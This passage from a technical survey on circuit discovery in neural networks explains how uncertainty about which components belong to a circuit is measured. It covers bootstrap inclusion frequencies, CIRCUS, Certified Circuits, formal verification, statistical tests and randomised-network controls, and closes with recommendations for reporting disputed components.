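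A direct test would be to train several transcoders on one model with different seeds, build circuits from each for the same prompts, and check whether these circuits agree with each other as much as circuits from repeated head-level searches do. Simply counting shared members would bias the comparison against features. Suppose two transcoders each give a circuit of ten features, and only 30% of the features in one transcoder have a match in the other. The circuits would then share about three features, a Jaccard overlap of 3/17, or 18%. This could happen even if both circuits described the same mechanism. Head-level searches avoid this problem because they always choose from the same list of heads.

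The test would therefore also need to compare what the circuits do. One way is to remove one circuit's directions from the model's activations and check whether the other circuit's features still carry the information needed for the task. If the information is gone, the two circuits probably describe the same region in different terms. If it remains, the model may contain a second representation of it, or the first circuit may have missed part of it.

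For now, there is more reason to expect feature circuits to vary than to be unique. They depend on the same choices of prompts, metric and cut-off as circuits of heads, and also on the choices made in training a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that dictionary training may add only modest variation for the features that matter most, at least in GPT-2. Researchers can reduce this variation further by all using one public dictionary, but their agreement would then partly reflect that dictionary and could disappear with a different one.

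## How uncertain membership is tested and reported

When repeated analyses of a behaviour give different circuits, publishing only one of them omits the disagreement. Several methods measure this disagreement for each component or edge. They repeat the analysis in different ways, so they cover different kinds of uncertainty.

### Inclusion frequency

An edge's inclusion frequency is the share of repeated analyses that select it. If B analyses give the edge sets E₁ to E_B, then

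s(e) = (number of these sets that contain e) / B

Bootstrap selection runs the same discovery method on many datasets, each made by resampling the original prompts, so the analyses differ only in their data. Méloux and colleagues used such datasets to measure how much whole circuits vary. Inclusion frequencies, which record how often each edge is selected, show which edges account for that variation.

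How often the method selects an edge depends on how far the edge's average score is from the cut-off, relative to the sampling error. Suppose the cut-off is 0.048 and an edge has an average score of 0.050, with a standard error of 0.004. The method will select the edge in about 69% of datasets. With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves and the frequency rises to 84%. With the original number of prompts and a cut-off of 0.052, the frequency is 31%. The model is the same in all three cases, so a frequency of 69% does not mean that the edge has a 69% probability of belonging to the circuit.

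Separate frequencies also don't show whether one edge can replace another. Suppose two edges each appear in 50 of 100 circuits. If both are borderline and the method selects them independently, about 25 circuits will contain both and about 25 will contain neither. If either edge can replace the other, and the method always keeps exactly one, no circuit will contain both or neither. Each edge has a frequency of 50% in both cases, so the researcher also has to count how often the edges appear together.

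### Pruning one graph under several settings

Parekh's CIRCUS method adapts stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010 and which chooses variables by how often they are selected across repeated subsamples of the data. CIRCUS varies the analyst's settings instead of the data. Stability selection limits false selections under certain assumptions about the samples, but CIRCUS uses a fixed list of settings that does not meet those assumptions, so it does not guarantee that limit.

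The method starts from a single attribution graph for one prompt and prunes it under B settings. Each setting combines a node threshold with an edge threshold, which determine how much of the total influence the remaining nodes and edges must account for, so higher thresholds keep more. CIRCUS then sorts the edges by inclusion frequency:

- core edges survive every setting (s = 1)
- contingent edges survive at least half of the settings, but not all
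- noise edges survive fewer than half

An edge that survives seven of nine settings has a frequency of 0.78 and is classed as contingent. Parekh describes contingent edges as alternative pathways worth reporting alongside the core, but the frequency alone does not show that an edge is an alternative pathway. If the two settings that removed the edge have the strictest edge thresholds, the edge may be weak. If they have the strictest node thresholds, pruning may have removed a component at one end of it. The edge's class also depends on which settings are tested. Without those two, the edge would survive all seven and join the core. With six more settings that remove it, its frequency would fall to 7/15, or 0.47, and it would count as noise.

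The settings must not be nested. If each one keeps every edge that a stricter one keeps (E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ … ⊆ E_B), the core is the strictest setting's circuit, E₁, and the other settings have no effect on it. For example, suppose a strict setting keeps edges a and b, a middle one keeps a, b and c, and a lenient one keeps a, b, c and d. Only a and b are in all three. When Parekh used three nested settings, the core matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

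Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them, and another keeps many nodes but few of the edges. With nine crossed settings, the core matched one of them on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the Llama prompts. This does not quite prove that the core is a new circuit, because if the two thresholds worked independently, the edges that survive all the crossed settings would be the same as those that survive a single setting strict on both thresholds, and that setting may not be among the nine.

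The cores were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting. With nine crossed settings, they retained 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. They retained more weight than the same number of edges drawn at random from the larger set on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts. With five crossed settings, they did so on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts, so the advantage over chance depends on which settings the analyst includes.

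Parekh also tested whether the core affects the output by replacing its nodes' activations on 20 prompts with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes that survived any setting. This is good evidence that the core contains important components, but the test did not examine its individual edges.

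Stability was a poor guide to an edge's importance. The rank correlation between stability and the approximate effect of ablating the edge was only 0.29. That analysis used three settings, so stability could take only three values. These were probably the nested settings, because the core has the same 625 edges as in the nested analysis. A larger set of crossed settings might give a different correlation. In the same analysis, 73% of the edges were noise, but about 6,200 contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence, so reporting only the core would leave out much of that influence.

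CIRCUS adds 0.19 seconds to the analysis because it reuses one graph. Every setting shares that graph and any transcoder errors in it, so CIRCUS cannot detect those errors. Parekh tested it only on short factual prompts in models of one to two billion parameters. Mahale's filability rule covers a much wider set of choices, but it measures agreement about a whole circuit rather than about each edge.

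### Random deletions from the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go back to varying the data, but they derive a guarantee from the frequencies. Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs an existing discovery method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then makes one of three decisions about each component or edge, using a confidence threshold τ:

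- include it if the method selects it in more than a share τ of all possible random subsets
- exclude it if the method leaves it out in more than a share τ
- abstain otherwise

The 1,000 runs only estimate these shares, so the procedure also requires a statistical margin. With τ at 0.95, it would include a component that appears in 990 of the 1,000 circuits and abstain on one that appears in 700. The final circuit contains only the included components, so a reader who sees just that circuit cannot tell which of the missing components were uncertain and which were confidently excluded.

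The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If r examples change, a random subset misses all of them with probability pʳ, and in those cases the changes cannot affect the result. The share of subsets in which the method selects a component can therefore move by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r, and rounding down to a whole number, gives the number of edits the guarantee covers:

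r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit.

The paper proves only that the majority vote cannot change, but it states the guarantee as if the decision itself could not change. Suppose the method selects a component on every subset, and someone then adds a photograph that makes the method drop that component whenever the photograph is present. The method now selects the component only when the random deletions remove the photograph, which happens 60% of the time. That is still a majority but is below 95%, so a second run would abstain. The proof does ensure that one edit cannot turn a confident inclusion into a confident exclusion, or the reverse.

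For the language tasks in GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. These large numbers come from very high deletion rates. With a deletion rate p of 0.99, a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets (0.99¹⁰⁰) would contain none. The procedure is then close to a vote among circuits that were each found from a single prompt, and it tolerates many edits mainly because each run depends on very little of the data.

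Anani and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. At their best sizes, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) and had an accuracy of 95%. Ordinary circuits used 70% and had an accuracy of 83%, while the full model's accuracy was 78%. These accuracies overstate how well the circuits classify images, because the researchers tested each circuit only on the photographs they had used to find it. Those photographs all came from the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. The size reductions on language tasks are easier to interpret. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 13% of the edges to answer every held-out prompt correctly, while the ordinary one needed 30%.

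The certified circuits were also repeatable. Over 40 runs with different random seeds, the mean overlap between circuits for the same ImageNet class was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. The seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted, while the model, photographs and discovery method stayed the same. Using 1,000 random subsets is therefore enough to get a repeatable circuit, but other circuits may also be possible.

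A stable circuit may still be one of several. Suppose edges A and B form an OR gate. ACDC keeps only the edge it tests second, so if it always tests A first, it will select B on every subset and A on none. The procedure will then include B and exclude A with high confidence. Testing the edges in the opposite order would reverse both decisions with the same confidence. More resampling would not reveal the alternative, but the overlap-penalised search of Chen and colleagues might find it.

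### Proofs over ranges of inputs

A circuit can match the model on every tested input and still differ from it on inputs in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with neural network verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous range. They define two guarantees, both with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full model's for every input in the range. The range might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount.
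- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the given images stays within δ of the model's for every set of values that an input in the range could produce in the excluded components.

To prove input-robustness, the full network and a copy of the circuit are combined into one network with a shared input, and a verifier proves a limit on the difference between their outputs. For patching-robustness, the circuit and the full network have separate inputs, and the components excluded from the circuit take their values from the full network. Patching-robustness removes the need to choose a single replacement value, but it covers zero ablation only if some input in the verified range sets those components to zero.

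Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits they had checked only on sampled images. The table gives the input-robustness results, with average sizes and times.

| Images | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Components, sampled | Components, verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
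| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, but robustness required only one to three extra components on average. Finding these circuits took longer than finding a circuit from samples, which took less than half a second.

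The method currently works only on small networks. Hadad and colleagues tested it on image classifiers from an annual competition for verification programs, and treated single neurons or convolutional filters as components. Their largest circuits had about 66 filters on average, while GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. They acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Applying the method to language would also require a suitable range of inputs, because most points between two token embeddings do not correspond to any word.

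### What "minimal" can mean

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, which can give different answers about whether a component belongs to a circuit. Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ each output x₁, v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR. Identical values cancel in pairs, so the result is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on every input.

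| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, so the table uses all six components instead. The locally minimal circuit fails the next requirement because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful alone. The last two circuits in the table share no components, but neither contains anything unnecessary. The five subset-minimal circuits are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. A researcher who reports that v₂ belongs to "the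 minimal circuit" therefore has to say which kind of minimality applies and whether other circuits meet the same requirement.

Stronger results are possible if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, because adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness gives a monotonic test if the range for patching includes the range for inputs and any combination of activations from different inputs also counts as attainable. With a monotonic test, a single pass that removes every component it can will produce a subset-minimal circuit.

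With a monotonic test, researchers can also prove a lower bound on the size of faithful circuits. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose they find the blocking sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. The smallest group with a member from each, called a minimum hitting set, is {b, d}, so every faithful circuit must have at least two components. If {b, d} is itself faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit. If not, the researchers look for more blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, and some of their circuits matched the lower bound exactly.

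Blocking sets also describe membership precisely. In the example, d belongs to every faithful circuit, a stronger claim than a high inclusion frequency. The set {a, b} shows that every faithful circuit needs at least one of a and b, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. Blocking sets would be a good way to describe redundant components in language models if researchers could apply verification to models that large.

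### Comparison with random circuits

Statistical tests for published circuits are older than these guarantees. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
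- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows for certain which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges that the path added, and record the effect. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if, after correcting for testing many edges, there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed 90% of the recorded effects.

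The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four found in trained models. Of those four, the induction and Python documentation circuits come from very small transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small.

| Test | Both Tracr circuits | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Year completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
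| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the circuits, starting with those that had the least effect. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the year-completion circuit without making either less faithful. A difference in method may explain why Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that all 26 heads in the IOI circuit pass their minimality test. They could first remove other heads, chosen to make the tested head look as important as possible, while Shi and colleagues tested each edge in the intact circuit, where connections to backup heads could easily look unnecessary.

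Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the circuit is presumed good unless the data show otherwise. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

They also proposed two more lenient tests that compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the remaining edges. So these circuits are far from random, even though most of them fail the strict tests. The removal test was unreliable when the replacement values came from another prompt. For IOI and year completion, corrupting the entire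 model did less damage than corrupting only the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the other heads normally counteract the IOI circuit, which may explain part of this result.

### Comparison with randomised networks

A random circuit in a trained model still contains learned parts. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers gives a stricter control, because any explanation found in such a network must come from the method, the architecture or the inputs. Méloux and co-authors argue for this control in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the number of tests.

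The researcher applies the same interpretability method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates the same score for each, such as the faithfulness of the circuit. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 copies score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

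Méloux and co-authors tested this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, rather than on circuits. They first trained probes to detect whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. In a third test, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the last layers clearly beat those on copies with random layers, although the token embeddings alone contained much of the information. Comparing a probe only with guessing can therefore lead researchers to credit a network with information that was already in its input.

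Applying the test to circuits raises two problems. First, a randomised network cannot perform IOI, so its clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, and the usual faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. Second, a low p-value for a whole circuit would not show that any one head belongs to it. Randomising a single block, another control that the paper suggests, would come closer to testing individual members. Later circuit studies have often used random parts of the trained model as controls instead, as Mahale did with edges and Li and Subramani did with components.

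*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows why statistical tests cannot choose between equally good circuits. In its example, an OR gate has components A and B that both copy a binary input X, so circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B}, which are symmetric, so no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

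A stricter test does settle the matter. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. Circuit {B} wrongly predicts 0 because it does not contain A. Circuit {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1, and only {A, B} predicts every result. But in normal operation A is never 1 when X is 0. Using the test therefore means choosing a circuit that also explains the altered model, and researchers face the same choice with backup heads. If no such test is used, the paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit.

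### Which uncertainty each method covers

| Method | Sampled data | Analyst's choices | Inputs not seen | Equal alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap selection | Yes | No | No | Only if the search sometimes finds them |
| CIRCUS | No | Pruning thresholds only | No | No |
| Certified Circuits | Yes, for up to r edits | No | No | No |
| Formal verification | No | Replacement values within a range | Yes, within a range | Partly, through blocking sets |
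| Tests against random circuits | Partly | No | No | No |
| Randomised networks | Partly | No | No | No |

Researchers can vary both the analysis settings and the data to find out why a component's membership is uncertain. Suppose they run nine settings on each of 100 bootstrap datasets, and an edge appears in 78% of the 900 circuits. If seven settings always select it and two never do, the disagreement comes entirely from the analyst's choices. If every setting selects it in about 78% of the datasets, the disagreement comes from the data, and more prompts should help. The overall frequency alone would not distinguish these cases. Neither pattern would rule out another circuit that the discovery method never finds.

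### What to report about a disputed component

A report that lists a component as a possible member should state:

- the exact question, including the prompts, replacement values, metric and cut-off, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that the set of equally good circuits depends on what the researcher asks of them
- the component's average effect and its inclusion frequency over bootstrap datasets, with the number of prompts, so that readers can see whether more data might settle the matter
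- its frequency over the analyst's settings, as in CIRCUS, with the full list of settings and the ones that removed it
- whether a procedure like that of Anani and colleagues included it, excluded it or abstained, along with the deletion rate and the number of edits covered
- how its effect compares with that of irrelevant edges, as in the minimality test of Shi and colleagues, and whether the researcher removed other components first
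- which of the four kinds of minimality the circuit meets, and the range of inputs and replacement values over which any proof holds
- which components can take its place, based on blocking sets, counts of how often components appear together or a search for alternative circuits, or else that the researcher did not look for any
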